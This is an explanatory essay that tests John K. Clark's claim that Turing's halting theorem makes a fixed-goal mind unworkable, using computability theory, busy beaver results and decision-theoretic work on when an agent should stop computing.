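# Can an agent with a fixed utility function decide rationally how much to compute when some questions are undecidable?

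## What is the claim, and what does it assume?

An agent that works out what to do by calculating must also decide how much to calculate. This is hard because some calculations never end, and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no single procedure can tell, for every calculation, whether it will end. John K. Clark, who has posted on futurist mailing lists since at least 1996, concludes from Turing's theorem that a mind with one permanent goal could not function. If Clark is right, nobody can make an artificial intelligence safe by choosing a good goal for it and making that goal permanent.

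Clark put the claim most fully on 22 November 2025, after Keith Henson forwarded Eric Drexler's essay *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (2025) to a discussion group and asked what could go wrong with giving an AI a few human motives, such as wanting people's good opinion. Drexler argues that intelligence does not come with its own goals. Present AI systems apply their abilities to the tasks people set them, and the familiar arguments that an AI would seek resources or protect itself assume that it has a final goal, which it need not have. Clark answered that an AI without goals could not do anything, but that its goals have to be temporary. He wrote that evolution never produced a mind with an unalterable goal because "Turing proved in 1935 that a mind like that couldn't work." Such a goal, he said, makes its owner "a sucker for getting drawn into an infinite loop and accomplishing nothing".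 In his account, boredom evolved as the remedy. It is "a judgement call on when to call it quits", after which the mind sets itself a more realistic goal. People differ in how soon they get bored, and Clark suspects that great mathematicians take a very long time. He holds that no goal or utility function is sacrosanct, not even survival or happiness.

The date is slightly off, since the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Turing* places the paper in 1936–7, but this doesn't affect the argument. In its usual modern form, the theorem is that no algorithm can solve the halting problem, which is to decide, for every program and every input, whether the program ever finishes. If a program finishes, we can find that out by running it, but one that is still running after a billion steps may stop at the next step or never. The theorem contains nothing about goals, minds or boredom, so Clark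 needs further premises to get from it to his conclusion.

### How the argument grew

Clark's standard example, a computer working on Goldbach's conjecture, is older than the argument. The conjecture says that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes (for instance, 10 is 3 + 7). Clark discussed the example in *Singularity Worship* (1996), where he thought a machine was more likely to find a counterexample than a proof.

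Four years later, Clark (2000), in *Re: The mathematics of effective perfection*, used the example to argue against Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence. Yudkowsky had suggested that a mind improved beyond the human level might have "effectively perfect" knowledge of itself. Clark argued that tomorrow you might prove Goldbach's conjecture or find a counterexample, but the conjecture might also be true and have no finite proof, in which case you will never find a proof or a counterexample. "You won't even know your task is hopeless", he wrote, so you might work at it for eternity without an answer. He added that nobody can assign meaningful probabilities to these outcomes, and that chimps, humans and their successors are all in the same position.

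In December of that year, Clark linked the conjecture in *Re: Immortality* to a machine that goes through the even numbers in order, tries to write each as a sum of two primes, and halts at the first one where this fails. The machine runs for ever if the conjecture is true and halts if it is false, so anyone who knew whether it halts would know whether the conjecture is true. Clark says that the conjecture may be "Turing undecidable", a phrase that conflates two ideas that usually have separate names. A class of yes-or-no questions, such as the halting problem, is undecidable if no single algorithm answers all of them correctly. A single statement is independent of a given set of axioms if they neither prove nor refute it. Clark's worry that the conjecture may be true but impossible for anyone to prove is about independence.

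In these early posts, Clark argues that a mind cannot predict what it will come up with. Someone replied in the same thread (2000) that a question requiring infinite computing power is not a fair test of self-knowledge. A person can know the simple rules by which cells on a grid switch on and off in the Game of Life without being able to say whether an arbitrary pattern will ever settle down. The objection has force against Clark's claim about self-knowledge, but it does not address his remark about working for eternity on a hopeless task. That remark needs an explanation of why the worker would not stop, and the explanation in the later posts is that the worker's goal is fixed.

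By October 2009 the dispute centred on goals. In *Alan Turing's results are profound, but not relevant here*, a post to SL4, a mailing list about superhuman intelligence, Powell (2009) responded impatiently to Clark. They disagreed partly over whether the theorem applies to real computers, whose memory is finite. Clark, as Powell quotes him, thought it obvious that limits on a machine with infinite memory also bind a lesser one. Powell also argued that having changeable goals gives no immunity to the halting problem. A mind that repeats the same attempt until the end of time, he wrote, "isn't a 'fixed goal mind', it's a moron." He considered getting bored and giving up to be formally the same as a device he had proposed earlier, a separate thread of the program that watches for lack of progress. Both are ways of noticing that the work isn't progressing and trying something else.

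Clark kept the argument and sent a version of it to the journal *Science* in April 2024, in response to an article that proposed tight restrictions on AI research. The letter, posted as Clark (2024) in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, criticizes Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, which make fictional robots put human safety first. Clark doubts that any intelligence could stay sane under an unalterable top goal, because the goal might turn out to be "impossible or ridiculous or put you into an infinite loop". Only the infinite loop has anything to do with Turing. An agent could, for example, pursue a ridiculous goal efficiently and finish on time.

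Clark has another reason, unrelated to loops, for thinking that top goals are flexible. Clark (2025) gave it in *When will the singularity happen?*, a few days before the reply to Drexler, while arguing with Brent Meeker about whether AI systems have motives. Clark described the rules evolution gave us as more like suggestions, each with exceptions, and said the same of the weights in a neural network. This claim about how brains and networks happen to be built could be correct even if the argument from Turing failed. In that case, a mind with rigid goals would be unusual but could still work.

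### Goals, utilities and computations

Decision theory has separate names for several things that the word "goal" covers in these posts. A utility function is a rule that gives each outcome a number, so that the agent prefers actions with a higher expected number. The expected utility of an action $a$ is

$$EU(a) = \sum_o P(o \mid a)\,U(o),$$

that is, the utility $U(o)$ of each possible outcome $o$, weighted by the probability of that outcome if the agent does $a$, and added up.

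Suppose that an agent's utility is the number of new theorems it has proved by the end of the century. It can work on a famous problem, with a 1% chance of proving 50 new theorems, or a routine one, with a 90% chance of proving one. The famous problem has an expected utility of 0.5 and the routine one 0.9, so the agent chooses the routine one. Then someone publishes a lemma that raises the chance of success on the famous problem to 5%. The famous problem now has an expected utility of 2.5, so the agent switches to it, even though its utility function has not changed.

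This is a fixed-utility agent, which means that its utility function never changes, though its beliefs, plans and subgoals may. Its final goal, which it pursues for its own sake, is to prove theorems. Working on the famous problem is a subgoal, which it pursues only because it expects this to serve the final goal.

Clark's 2000 remark about meaningful probabilities matters here because the calculation needs a probability for each outcome. If an agent cannot assign a sensible probability to "this search will succeed", it cannot compare continuing with giving up, and the switch in the example could never happen. Clark does not repeat the remark in his later versions, but those versions are much easier to dispute without it.

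An agent chooses between actions in the world, and it also chooses between computations when it decides which line of reasoning to follow next and when to stop reasoning and act. Choosing between computations is called metareasoning. A chess player with a clock makes both kinds of choice, deciding which move to make and how long to think about it.

A related argument in Passamonti's *Why Machines Can't Be Moral* (2024) shows what happens when an agent chooses only between actions. Passamonti imagines a military drone that has learned its moral principles from data about human conduct. The drone has decided to strike an airbase when its sensors detect civilians near the target. It must now work out whether a strike still fits its commitments to destroy military targets, minimise collateral damage and respect international law. It flies on while it computes, and if the computation never ends,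 it carries out the strike, because that was the last action it settled on. Passamonti then adds a "Moral Checking Machine" to certify beforehand that the drone will always reach a decision, and argues from the halting problem that no such machine is possible, whereas a human operator would always decide something.

In this story, continuing to compute is itself an action with terrible consequences. But the drone has no rule for deciding how long to compute, such as "if there is no answer within two seconds, abort". Passamonti concludes only that nobody can certify in advance that every evaluation will finish, not that any particular evaluation will run forever. Passamonti also does not blame fixed goals or propose changing them, so the essay supports Clark's worry about endless computation but does not address his proposed cure.

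### The argument in steps

In these terms, Clark's reasoning is roughly as follows. The numbering and wording are a reconstruction, since he never sets it out in this form.

1. The agent's top goal cannot change.
2. Some of the tasks that the agent might take up for the sake of that goal never finish.
3. No general test identifies those tasks.
4. An agent that cannot drop its goal cannot drop a task it has taken up for the sake of that goal.
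5. So the agent may take up a task that never finishes, and then it computes for ever.
6. Only the ability to change goals prevents this.

Premise 1 describes the kind of agent in question. A program that counts upwards without limit is an example of premise 2, and so is the Goldbach machine if the conjecture is true. "Infinite loop" in Clark's posts must include programs like these, which run forever without returning to an earlier state. The Goldbach machine, for instance, is always testing a new number. Premise 3 is Turing's theorem.

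Premise 4 moves from the goal to the task, and no theorem supports that step. Whether the step is legitimate depends on what "top goal" means. If the agent's top goal is to carry out a certain search, the goal and the task are the same thing, so an agent that can't give up one can't give up the other. But if the top goal is a utility function, the task is a subgoal. The theorem-proving agent above can then leave the famous problem for something that looks more promising without changing its utility function.

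Clark moves between these readings. In his 2024 letter, the bored mind gives up a train of thought that does not seem to be leading anywhere, but in his reply to Drexler a year and a half later, it gives up a goal. He presents both as the same solution to the same problem. However, an agent with a permanent goal might often abandon a train of thought, so if that is all boredom amounts to, premise 4 is false.

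An everyday example has the same ambiguity. In *Complex Novelty*, Yudkowsky recalls working on a Rubik's Cube on and off for months as a child, until he applied the methods from a library book and discovered that his cube was unsolvable because somebody had taken it apart and reassembled it in an impossible position. The halting problem does not apply here, since a cube has only finitely many positions, but the boy was in the situation Clark describes, where the task was hopeless and he could not tell this from his failures. He also put the cube down many times in those months. On Clark's account, one goal replaced another each time he did so. A decision theorist would more likely say that he wanted the same things throughout and put the cube down when something else seemed a better use of his time.

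Clark could reply that "top" may mean more than "final". Asimov's laws, for example, form a strict ranking, in which the smallest gain for the first law outweighs any gain for the ones below it. An agent with a goal of that kind, and only one visible way to serve it, might never find a reason to stop, because everything it gave up by continuing would be something it ranks lower. Premise 4 is most plausible for such an agent. It is much less plausible for one that weighs many outcomes on a single scale, because searching takes time from other things it values.

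The rest of the argument depends on this premise. Without it, steps 1 to 3 allow the agent to keep its goal and abandon the task. Step 5 then does not follow, and step 6 is a solution to a problem that nobody has shown the agent to have.

### Three claims in one

"Getting drawn into an infinite loop and accomplishing nothing" packs two claims together, and the praise of boredom adds another. They can come apart.

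The claim that a fixed-utility agent may compute forever is about what is possible, so a single task on which the agent did so would make it true. Clark's word "sucker" suggests the stronger claim that the agent is likely to be caught this way. Turing's theorem shows that no test works for all programs, but it doesn't establish how often an agent would meet a program that defeats every test it has.

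An agent that never stops computing can still achieve things. It could give the Goldbach search one hour in every thousand, never finish it, and get a great deal done in the other 999. Some goals can also be partly achieved along the way. An agent that wants as many digits of pi as possible will never finish, but it gains a little with every digit. Whether an intelligent machine could have such a goal is disputed. A reader commenting on the *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* reports that the AI researcher Ben Goertzel thinks nobody could design one with an all-consuming interest in pi, and objects that some humans are obsessed with it. If such a machine is possible, endless computation would serve its goal.

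Powell attacked the claim that changing goals would help. An agent that can change its goals has no halting test either, so it has to get bored on some other ground, such as the hours spent or the lack of progress. Powell's point is that a monitor could use the same ground in an agent with a fixed goal. Clark could reply that such an agent would have no motive to heed the monitor, but that repeats premise 4. An agent can also get bored too early, one step before finding the counterexample. It is also unclear by what measure a change of goal helps. If an agent gives up Goldbach's conjecture for gardening, the change may be a success by the new goal, but it looks like a failure by the old one because the conjecture is still unsettled. Clark's talk of a "more realistic" goal suggests that he cares about getting something done, whatever it is.

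Others do not expect machines with fixed goals to get bored. The website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, under the heading *Won't it realize that its goals are boring?*, considers an AI that is trying to make as many tiny titanium cubes as possible. It says the AI would not feel boredom by default, because boredom comes from human biology and ancestry. On Clark's view, such a machine would eventually have to get bored of making cubes or risk getting stuck on a problem it could neither solve nor abandon.

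## What does the halting problem rule out, and what does it leave open?

In Clark's argument, only the step about tests is supported by a theorem. Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, compared a person doing a calculation to a machine with a finite number of states and a tape divided into squares. At each step the machine reads one square, and its state and the symbol on that square determine what it does next. With enough tape, such a Turing machine can do anything an ordinary computer program can, so a theorem about what Turing machines cannot do also applies to programs.

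### The proof

The textbook proof shows that there is no program H that, for every program p and input x, finishes and outputs "halts" if p finishes on x and "runs forever" if it does not.

1. A program is a piece of text, so it can serve as an input, even to itself. We can therefore use H to find out whether p finishes when its input is its own text.
2. Build a new program, D. Given a program p, D first runs H on p with p as input. If H outputs "halts", D goes into a loop and never finishes. If H outputs "runs forever", D stops at once.
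3. Now run D on its own text. If H outputs "halts" for this case, D loops, so H was wrong. If H outputs "runs forever", D stops, so H was wrong again.
4. H had to output one or the other, so H is not right about every program.

*Hilbert's tenth problem for finitely generated rings* (2026) traces the trick to Georg Cantor. If each whole number n is assigned a set of whole numbers, we can collect every n that is not in its own set. This new set differs from the nth set in whether it contains n, so it cannot be any of the assigned sets. In the same way, D would halt on exactly those programs that do not halt on themselves, so it would differ from every program, including itself.

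The construction also applies to real testers, such as one that is never wrong but sometimes runs forever without answering. The D built from this tester must run forever on its own text, because D waits for the tester's answer and either answer would be wrong. Whoever built D therefore knows this, but the tester will never output it. A second tester could include this case as a special rule, but the same construction would then produce a second D for which the second tester gives no correct answer.

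So every tester fails on some program, but no single program defeats every tester. Given one program and one input, either the algorithm that always outputs "halts" or the one that always outputs "runs forever" is right, even if nobody knows which. That is enough to make the single case decidable. As *Frustration-freeness is decidable but unprovable* (2026) points out, a problem is decidable if a suitable machine exists, whether or not anyone can construct it.

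### Time limits and monitors

An agent can still determine correctly whether many programs halt. A program without loops halts, and so does one that counts down from a hundred. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, give the example of a feed-forward neural network, which performs a fixed number of arithmetic operations and so always halts. Any finite combination of such networks halts too. Halting is no longer guaranteed if the network runs in a loop until it produces an end marker, as a language model does. Developers restore the guarantee by stopping the loop after a fixed number of steps.

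A step limit does not conflict with Turing's theorem. Adding one to a program creates a different program that is certain to halt, so nobody needs to know whether the original would.

Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, describe an AI agent that uses a computing device to run a program and waits for the output. If the program never halts, the agent is stuck. This is very close to what Clark fears, and it happens because the agent waits without a limit. If a monitor interrupts after a million steps and returns "no answer yet", the agent can move on to its next action.

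### Answers that come only on one side

The halting problem is semidecidable, meaning that some procedure will confirm every "yes" answer but may run forever if the answer is "no". One such procedure is to run the program and wait for it to halt.

An algorithm can list all the programs that halt. It runs the first program for one step, then the first two for two steps each, then the first three for three, and so on, writing down each program that stops. Every halting program eventually appears on the list. No algorithm can list all the programs that run forever. If one could, we could generate both lists side by side and wait for a given program to appear on one of them, which would solve the halting problem.

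Many famous mathematical questions have this lopsided form. *The Comprehensibility Theorem and the Foundations of Artificial Intelligence* (Charlesworth, 2014) describes a program of fewer than two dozen lines that searches for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem, meaning positive whole numbers with $a^n + b^n = c^n$ and $n$ greater than 2. Mathematicians took over 350 years to prove the theorem, which implies that the program never halts. Clark's own example also needs only a small program. *Three announcements*, a 2016 blog post by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, reports that a colleague had verified a 43-state Turing machine that halts exactly if Goldbach's conjecture is false.

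A proof can establish that a machine never halts even when running it can't. In September 2026 Joseph Shunia presented a 120-state machine that halts if and only if the Riemann hypothesis is false, according to BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026), a monthly digest by people who study small Turing machines. A proof of the hypothesis would therefore prove that Shunia's machine runs forever. Aaronson remarked ten years earlier that after such a proof one state would be enough, since a machine that loops forever would meet the same condition.

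### No formula for waiting long enough

For very small programs, an agent can tell that a program will never halt by running it for long enough. The busy beaver function, which Tibor Radó defined in 1962, gives the number of steps required. *Hardness of busy beaver value BB(15)* (2021) defines BB(n) as the largest number of steps that any n-state, two-symbol machine takes before halting, among those that halt when started on a blank tape. BB(5) is 47,176,870, and researchers posted the full proof in September 2025, according to BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2025). So if such a machine has five states and is still running after 47,176,870 steps, the agent can give up on it, because it will never halt.

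No algorithm can supply such a limit for every n. Aaronson gives the reason in a reply to a reader of his 2016 post. Given an upper bound on BB(n), you could find out which n-state machines halt by running each one until it halted or passed the bound. An algorithm that produced a bound for every n would therefore solve the halting problem. This holds even for machines that take an input, because extra states can first write the input on the tape. So BB(n) outgrows every computable function.

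A limit that is safe for all six-state machines exists, but it is already too long for any agent to wait. As of November 2026, BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* lists the exact value as unsolved, with a lower bound of 10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8. Here 10↑↑8 is a tower of eight tens, each the exponent of the one below. That number is the height of a second tower of tens, whose value is the height of a third.

### Undecidable classes and independent statements

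Clark feared that Goldbach's conjecture might be true but have no proof. This is a worry about independence, which is always relative to particular axioms, usually ZFC (the Zermelo–Fraenkel axioms of set theory with the axiom of choice). Charlesworth notes that, by the current standard, a proof is rigorous if someone could in principle write it out from these axioms.

Independence and undecidability are different, but undecidability can lead to independence. A computer can list every theorem of ZFC by checking all possible proofs in order. Assume that ZFC proves nothing false about halting. If it also proved, for every machine that runs forever, that the machine never halts, we could decide whether any machine halts by running it while searching for such a proof. That is impossible, so some machines run forever although ZFC cannot prove that they do.

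*The Busy Beaver Competition* (2009) describes a machine M that lists the theorems of ZFC and stops if it finds the theorem "M does not stop". If M stopped, ZFC would have proved that M does not stop, but the finite record of M's run would also be a proof that M stops, so ZFC would contradict itself. So if ZFC is consistent, M runs forever and ZFC cannot prove that it does.

Another such machine searches the proofs in ZFC for a contradiction and halts if it finds a proof that 0 = 1. If ZFC is consistent, the machine runs forever. But by Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, so ZFC cannot prove that the machine runs forever. If ZFC is also sound, meaning that it proves nothing false, it cannot prove that the machine halts either.

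*A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory* (Yedidia and Aaronson, 2016) describes such a machine with 7,910 states, which tests a statement about graphs instead of looking for a contradiction. According to the table in BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence*, the smallest known machine had 432 states in August 2025. Vladimir Reshetnikov's 215-state machine has held the record since 21 October 2026, after several improvements that month, some of them found with the help of ChatGPT. ZFC therefore cannot determine BB(215), since anyone who knew that number could find out whether the 215-state machine halts. Aaronson conjectures that ZFC cannot determine even BB(20).

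This is about as close as the theory comes to Clark's trap. An agent that wanted to know whether Reshetnikov's machine halts, and accepted nothing but a halt or a proof from ZFC, would wait forever if ZFC is sound. But the agent could accept proofs from other axioms, and a statement that is independent of one list of axioms may be easy to prove from another. Mathematicians who believe that ZFC is consistent already believe that the machine never halts, and they can prove it immediately if they add "ZFC is consistent" as an axiom. The same problem then arises for a machine that searches the enlarged system for contradictions, so no list of axioms that a computer can generate, and that proves only truths, settles every case.

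A proof that Goldbach's conjecture is independent of ZFC would show that the conjecture is true. If it were false, some even number would be a counterexample, and ZFC could verify that with a finite amount of arithmetic. ZFC would then refute the conjecture, so the conjecture would not be independent. An agent that proved independence could therefore stop working on the question.

### Does finite memory get round the theorem?

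Unlike real computers, Turing's machines have unlimited tape, and Powell based his main technical objection to Clark on this difference. He cited a theorem that one can in principle always detect a computation that will never halt if the computer has finite memory. The theorem is correct.

Take a computer with b bits of memory whose control unit has q states. It is deterministic and receives nothing from outside while it runs. Its complete condition at any moment consists of the control state and the contents of memory, so the number of possible conditions is

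$$N = q \cdot 2^b.$$

A deterministic machine with N possible conditions either halts within N steps or never halts. If it runs for N steps without halting, it has passed through N + 1 conditions, counting the first, so it must have been in at least one of them twice. Because it is deterministic, it does the same thing after the second visit as after the first, and so repeats the same cycle forever.

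Powell's post miscounts the conditions by multiplying the number of control states by $b^2$, the square of the number of bits, instead of by $2^b$. The error matters because Powell goes on to argue that the method is practical. He suggests that a machine mind could split its code into small functions, each using a few mebibytes of memory, and check them separately, with "terabytes or less of possible states" to go through. One mebibyte is 8,388,608 bits. The square of that is about 70 trillion, which would fit his estimate, but the correct number of conditions has more than two and a half million digits.

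The method in Powell's post also marks off every condition the computer has been in, which would take an impossible amount of storage. An observer can avoid this by starting two copies of the computation together and advancing one copy one step at a time and the other two. If the computation halts, the fast copy halts first. If it falls into a cycle, both copies end up in the cycle, and the fast one gains one step on the slow one each time until their conditions are identical. This happens within the slow copy's first N steps. The observer stores only two conditions at a time, so roughly twice the memory is enough to check whether a single run halts, although Melo and colleagues write that checking a finite computer takes "a much bigger computer".

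The main obstacle is time. A computer with a single kilobyte of memory, or 8,000 bits, has at least $2^{8000}$ possible states, which is about $10^{2408}$. At a billion steps a second, going through them would take more than $10^{2391}$ years. Two-copy detection is useful when a program soon enters a short loop, and it would free an agent stuck in one, but the loop isn't guaranteed to be short. Franco and Gershenson similarly conclude that limiting their agents' context, values and running time makes safety decidable but still intractable.

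No program can predict, in far fewer than T steps, whether any given program will finish within T steps. If such a tester existed, one could write a program that runs the tester on itself and does the opposite, stopping at once if the tester predicts it won't finish in time and otherwise idling past step T. Clark's reply to Powell, that limits on infinite machines surely carry over to finite ones, was wrong about the halting theorem itself, but this version of it is true.

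The finite memory of real computers doesn't help with the Goldbach search. On a real computer, the search would eventually run out of room to write down the next number and stop. We would then know that this computer halts on this program, but not whether the conjecture is true.

### Boredom as a timer

Clark proposes boredom as a remedy for the missing test. Boredom requires a stopping rule, which takes what the agent has computed so far and returns "go on" or "give up". The rule may count steps, measure progress or do something much subtler, as long as a computer could carry it out.

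Suppose two agents use the same stopping rule. When the rule returns "give up", the first agent gets bored and adopts a new goal. The second agent, which has a fixed utility function and runs the rule in parallel with its work, drops the task and looks for another way to serve the same goal. Both agents stop at the same step on any given task, so the second gets stuck forever only where the first would too. Changing goals therefore gives no extra power against undecidability. Powell made the same point when he called boredom equivalent to a monitoring thread.

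This holds even if the rule is complicated. If boredom depends partly on chance or outside events, the fixed-goal agent can use the same random source and observe the same events. If it depends on what the bored agent currently wants, the fixed-goal agent can keep a record of what those wants would have been. Clark could claim that no computer can carry out boredom, but then he could not recommend it for artificial minds. The comparison leaves open whether a fixed-goal agent would have any reason to obey the timer, because that depends on its utility function and not on what is computable.

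Neither agent can have a rule that always abandons a search that would fail and never abandons one that would succeed. With such a rule, you could solve the halting problem by running any program under it and waiting until the program halted or the rule returned "give up". So every computable rule either abandons some searches that would have succeeded or runs forever on some that would not. Every such rule goes wrong on infinitely many programs. If it went wrong on only finitely many, a table of the right answers for those programs would correct it, and the halting problem would be solvable.

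Different stopping rules make different mistakes. The two-copy method never abandons a search that would have finished, but it would watch a Goldbach search forever if the conjecture is true and memory is unlimited. A mind that always gets bored eventually never gets stuck forever, but it abandons infinitely many searches that it could have completed. Great mathematicians may well be as slow to get bored as Clark suspects, but a longer limit also means more steps spent on searches that never end. An agent that waits a billion steps finds everything that an agent with a limit of a million finds, and more, but it spends 999 million more steps on every endless search.

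## What makes an agent with a fixed goal stop computing?

A timer can interrupt an agent whose goal never changes, but the agent has a reason to stop only if stopping serves that goal. In decision theory, stopping eventually does, because computing uses time and energy that could serve the goal in other ways, so beyond some point more computing lowers the agent's expected utility. To find that point, we can treat a computation like any other action, one that uses time and energy and has results the agent can only estimate beforehand.

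### What a computation is worth

The method grew out of a calculation about information. In 1966 the decision analyst Ronald Howard worked out how much a decision maker should pay to learn a fact before choosing. Halpern and Pass (2011), in *I Don't Want to Think About it Now*, illustrate this with an investor who can buy a bond or a stock. The bond yields 1 unit of utility for certain. The stock yields 3 with probability 2/3 and loses 4 with probability 1/3, so its expected utility is only 2/3, and the investor buys the bond. An investor who could first find out how the stock will do would buy it in the good case and the bond in the bad case. That gives an expected utility of

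$$\tfrac{2}{3}\cdot 3 + \tfrac{1}{3}\cdot 1 = \tfrac{7}{3},$$

so the information is worth 7/3 − 1 = 4/3. All of this value comes from the chance that the investor will choose differently. If the stock yielded 2 in the bad case, the investor would buy it either way, and the information would be worth nothing.

Now suppose that the investor has all the relevant data but needs a long calculation to get the answer from it. Standard decision theory gives this calculation no value, because it assumes that an agent already knows everything that follows from what it knows. Halpern and Pass give an example in which this is clearly wrong for a limited agent. A secret number worth $1,000,000 is in a safe whose combination has 40 binary digits, and someone offers to sell you the first 20. Standard decision theory gives those digits no value, because they don't change the probability of any value of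 the secret. But most people would pay for them, because they reduce the number of combinations left to try from about a trillion to about a million.

The statistician I. J. Good proposed in 1952 that the time and effort of reasoning should be taken into account. According to *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* (Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman, 1989), Good distinguished "Type I" rationality, which ignores the effort of working out the best choice, from "Type II" rationality, which includes it. He remarked that "less good methods may therefore sometimes be preferred". In 1968 Good applied the idea to chess programs, and the same year J. E. Matheson extended Howard's calculation from information to analysis and computation.

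Eric Horvitz developed it for medical programs. Horvitz (2013), in *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints*, a paper that first appeared in 1987, divides the value of running a program into what the better answer is worth and what it costs to get it. Two years later, Horvitz and two colleagues defined the expected value of computing for a further time t. In simplified notation, it is

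$$EVC(t) = EU(\text{decide after } t) - EU(\text{decide now}),$$

where the first term already includes any harm done by the delay. If this is zero or less for every t, the agent should stop and act.

Their example is an automated assistant in an intensive-care unit. A 75-year-old woman suddenly has trouble breathing, and the program must decide whether to recommend a mechanical ventilator. If she is in respiratory failure, she needs it immediately. If she is not, the ventilator may mean a long hospital stay and a high risk of dying from something like pneumonia. The ventilator is the better choice if the probability of respiratory failure is above a threshold.

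Calculating this probability exactly can take a long time because it depends on a network of 37 linked medical variables. But the program calculates an upper and a lower bound that move closer together as it runs. On the computer used in 1989, the gap typically halved about every 36 seconds. Suppose that the threshold is 0.3 and that after 72 seconds the bounds are 0.40 and 0.65. The exact probability is still unknown, but it must be above the threshold, so the patient should get the ventilator. More computing could only delay the treatment, so its value is negative and the program should stop. In sample cases, Horvitz and colleagues found that the program could settle the decision well before it finished calculating the probability.

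Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald extended this from single computations to sequences of them between 1988 and 1991. Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2017) restate their definition in *Learning to select computations*. The value of a computation is the expected improvement in the final decision if the agent performs it and then continues optimally, minus the utility lost to all the computing this involves. The definition has to include the later computations because some computations are only worth doing as a first step.

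### Stopping as one of the options

In *Selecting Computations* (2014, first version 2012), Hay, Russell and colleagues turn this into a precise decision problem. An agent must eventually choose one of $k$ actions, whose utilities $U_1, \dots, U_k$ all lie between 0 and 1. It is uncertain about these utilities but can perform computations whose results are evidence about them.

The state s of the process is the list of results so far, and $\mu_i(s)$ is the expected utility of action i given those results. In each state the agent has two kinds of option:

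- It can perform another computation. This costs c, and the result joins the list.
- It can stop and take the action that currently looks best, which has expected utility $\max_i \mu_i(s)$.

A policy is a rule that picks one of these options in every state, so every policy contains a stopping rule. If a policy π performs N computations after state s and stops in state $S_N$, its value is

$$V^{\pi}(s) = E\left[\max_i \mu_i(S_N) - cN\right].$$

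Write $V^*(s)$ for the highest value that any policy can achieve from s, and $s_E$ for the state after the agent adds the result of a computation E. The value of that computation is then

$$VOC(E, s) = E\left[V^*(s_E)\right] - c - \max_i \mu_i(s).$$

Stopping is optimal exactly when no available computation has a positive value. *Search as Computation Allocation* (Tuisov, 2026) gives the same rule for a more general process in which some computations use more resources than others.

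The utilities and the price stay the same. Only the list of results changes, and this changes the agent's estimates of what its actions are worth. To make what Clark calls a judgement about when to quit, the agent compares two expected utilities, both calculated from the same utility function.

The process requires each computation to end, because the agent sees its result before choosing again. An agent facing a possibly endless search therefore has to divide it into pieces, each with a step limit, and decide after each piece whether to continue.

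### Why an optimal agent stops

The central result for Clark's argument is Theorem 5 of Hay and colleagues. If an agent in state s follows the optimal policy, the expected number of further computations satisfies

$$E[N] \le \frac{1}{c}\left(E\left[\max_i U_i\right] - \max_i \mu_i(s)\right),$$

and the agent stops with probability one. The quantity in brackets is the value of perfect information, which is how much the agent would gain on average if it could learn all the utilities at once for nothing. For the investor above, it was 4/3. Here it cannot exceed 1, because the utilities lie between 0 and 1. So at a price of 0.001 per computation, an optimal agent performs at most 1,000 computations on average, and fewer if there is less to learn.

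The proof needs only the formula for the value of a policy.

1. The agent could stop at once, which is worth $\max_i \mu_i(s)$. The optimal policy is worth at least as much.
2. Suppose that a policy had an infinite expected number of computations. Its expected cost would be infinite, while the final decision would contribute at most 1. Its value would be minus infinity, which is worse than stopping at once. So the optimal policy has a finite expected number of computations.
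3. However much the agent has learned by the time it stops, it cannot do better on average than if it had known all the utilities. So $E[\max_i \mu_i(S_N)]$ is at most $E[\max_i U_i]$.
4. Putting these together,

$$\max_i \mu_i(s) \le E\left[\max_i U_i\right] - cE[N],$$

and rearranging this gives the bound.

5. If the agent had any positive probability of computing forever, the expected number of computations would be infinite. Step 2 rules this out, so the agent stops with probability one.

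The proof relies on two assumptions. First, utilities must be bounded, because otherwise the prospect of ever larger gains might justify any amount of computation. Second, each computation must reduce the agent's utility by at least some fixed positive amount c, though the reduction can vary. Without these assumptions the proof fails, and an agent with a fixed goal may have reason to compute forever.

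On the other hand, the agent does not have to be optimal. The proof uses optimality only in step 1, to show that the policy does at least as well on average as stopping immediately. Any other policy that does so obeys the same bound and also stops with probability one, even if the agent is quite bad at deciding how long to think.

The agent also doesn't need a test for halting. Every computable stopping rule makes mistakes, and even an optimal policy will sometimes abandon a search that would have succeeded. Its expected utility already includes those losses, and the policy is optimal because avoiding them would lose more utility than it gained.

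So premise 4 of Clark's argument, that an agent which cannot drop its goal cannot drop a task, is false for this kind of agent. Its utility function never changes, but with probability one it stops computing and acts.

### Runs with no fixed maximum

Hay and colleagues also write that "it is possible for an optimal policy to compute forever", which seems to contradict their theorem. Their Example 3 explains the remark. In it, an agent must choose between two actions, and the utility of each is its chance of success. The first succeeds half the time. The second succeeds either 1/3 or 2/3 of the time, and the agent initially considers the two rates equally likely. It can simulate the second action as often as it likes, but each simulation subtracts from its utility.

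All that matters about the results is the number of successes minus the number of failures. Each success doubles the odds that the true rate is 2/3, and each failure halves them. With two more successes than failures, the odds are 4 to 1, and the second action has an expected utility of

$$\tfrac{4}{5}\cdot\tfrac{2}{3} + \tfrac{1}{5}\cdot\tfrac{1}{3} = 0.6.$$

Suppose that a simulation costs 0.005. The optimal policy is then to continue while the difference is −1, 0 or 1, and to stop when it reaches 2 in either direction. Starting from a tie, the agent performs two simulations. If both succeed or both fail, it stops. If one succeeds and one fails, it is back at a tie. Whichever rate is the true one, the probability of returning to a tie is

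$$2 \cdot \tfrac{2}{3} \cdot \tfrac{1}{3} = \tfrac{4}{9}.$$

The paper mistakenly gives this probability as 1/3, but the conclusion is the same. The probability that the agent is still going after 2k simulations is $(4/9)^k$. It performs 3.6 simulations on average, well within the limit of about 16.7 from Theorem 5, and exceeds 20 in only about 3 runs out of 10,000. It can exceed any given number of simulations, but the probability of an endless run is zero, because it is smaller than $(4/9)^k$ for every k. The optimal policy can compute forever in the sense that endless alternation between success and failure is a possible sequence, and the policy would never stop on it.

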